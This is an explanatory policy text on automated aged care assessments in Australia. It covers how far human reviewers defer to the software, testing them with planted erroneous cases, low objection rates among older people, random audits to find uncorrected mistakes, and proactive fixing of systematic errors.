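Reviewers changed the decision in 22 percent of finished cases, or in 59 percent of the 224 cases where they either changed or affirmed it. At an earlier Senate hearing, the department had reported a different decision in only 24 of 181 finished reviews. The 59 percent figure shows that reviewers are willing to depart from the original decision once someone has objected. It is weak evidence of how they act in routine checks, where nobody has pointed to a problem. It also doesn't show what they changed, which may often have been the answers entered into the tool.

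An agency can measure how much reviewers defer to the software by planting errors. It copies 50 closed cases, gives each copy a wrong category and mixes them with 450 ordinary cases for reviewers to check as usual. If reviewers catch 20 of the 50, the human check stops 40 percent of mistakes of that kind. The agency can then hide the software's choice until the reviewer has made one, and see whether reviewers catch a larger share. Because the planted cases are copies, the test doesn't make any resident wait longer.

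### People who never object

Assessors completed more than 200,000 aged care assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, fewer than one person in 100 asked for a review after the tool became mandatory. Some of the others were no doubt satisfied, but people assessed with the tool are often ill, have dementia or can't use a website, and many have nobody to help them ask.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) argues that a system based on complaints places too much of a burden on older people. A formal complaint may recreate the imbalance of power experienced by those who have lived through trauma or spent time in institutions. The submission adds that an agency should deal with problems before they cause harm, without relying on older people to complain afterwards. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman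 probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) calls for accessible reviews.

An agency can easily lower some barriers by accepting objections by phone, in any language and from a relative, neighbour or doctor, and by sending notices in the language the person used. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *My Aged Care Review* recommends more face-to-face help, which costs more but reaches people who would never open a notice. None of these measures helps someone who doesn't realise there has been a mistake.

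To find those people, staff have to check cases that nobody has complained about. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, and 100 people object, 60 of them rightly. Staff then review a random 300 of the other 9,900 decisions and find 15 mistakes, or 5 percent. That suggests about 500 uncorrected mistakes among people who never objected, with a plausible range of 300 to 800. The estimate of 500 is roughly eight times the number of mistakes corrected through objections. If the mistakes in the sample are concentrated among people assessed by phone (about 24 percent in Australia) or people who wrote in a second language, staff can check more of those cases next.

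A successful objection can help people who didn't make one, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. Once a reviewer finds the cause, the agency can search its records for every case with the same feature. For example, Australia's department could look for everyone with motor neurone disease whom the tool had ranked before June, reassess them and send each a new notice without waiting to be asked.
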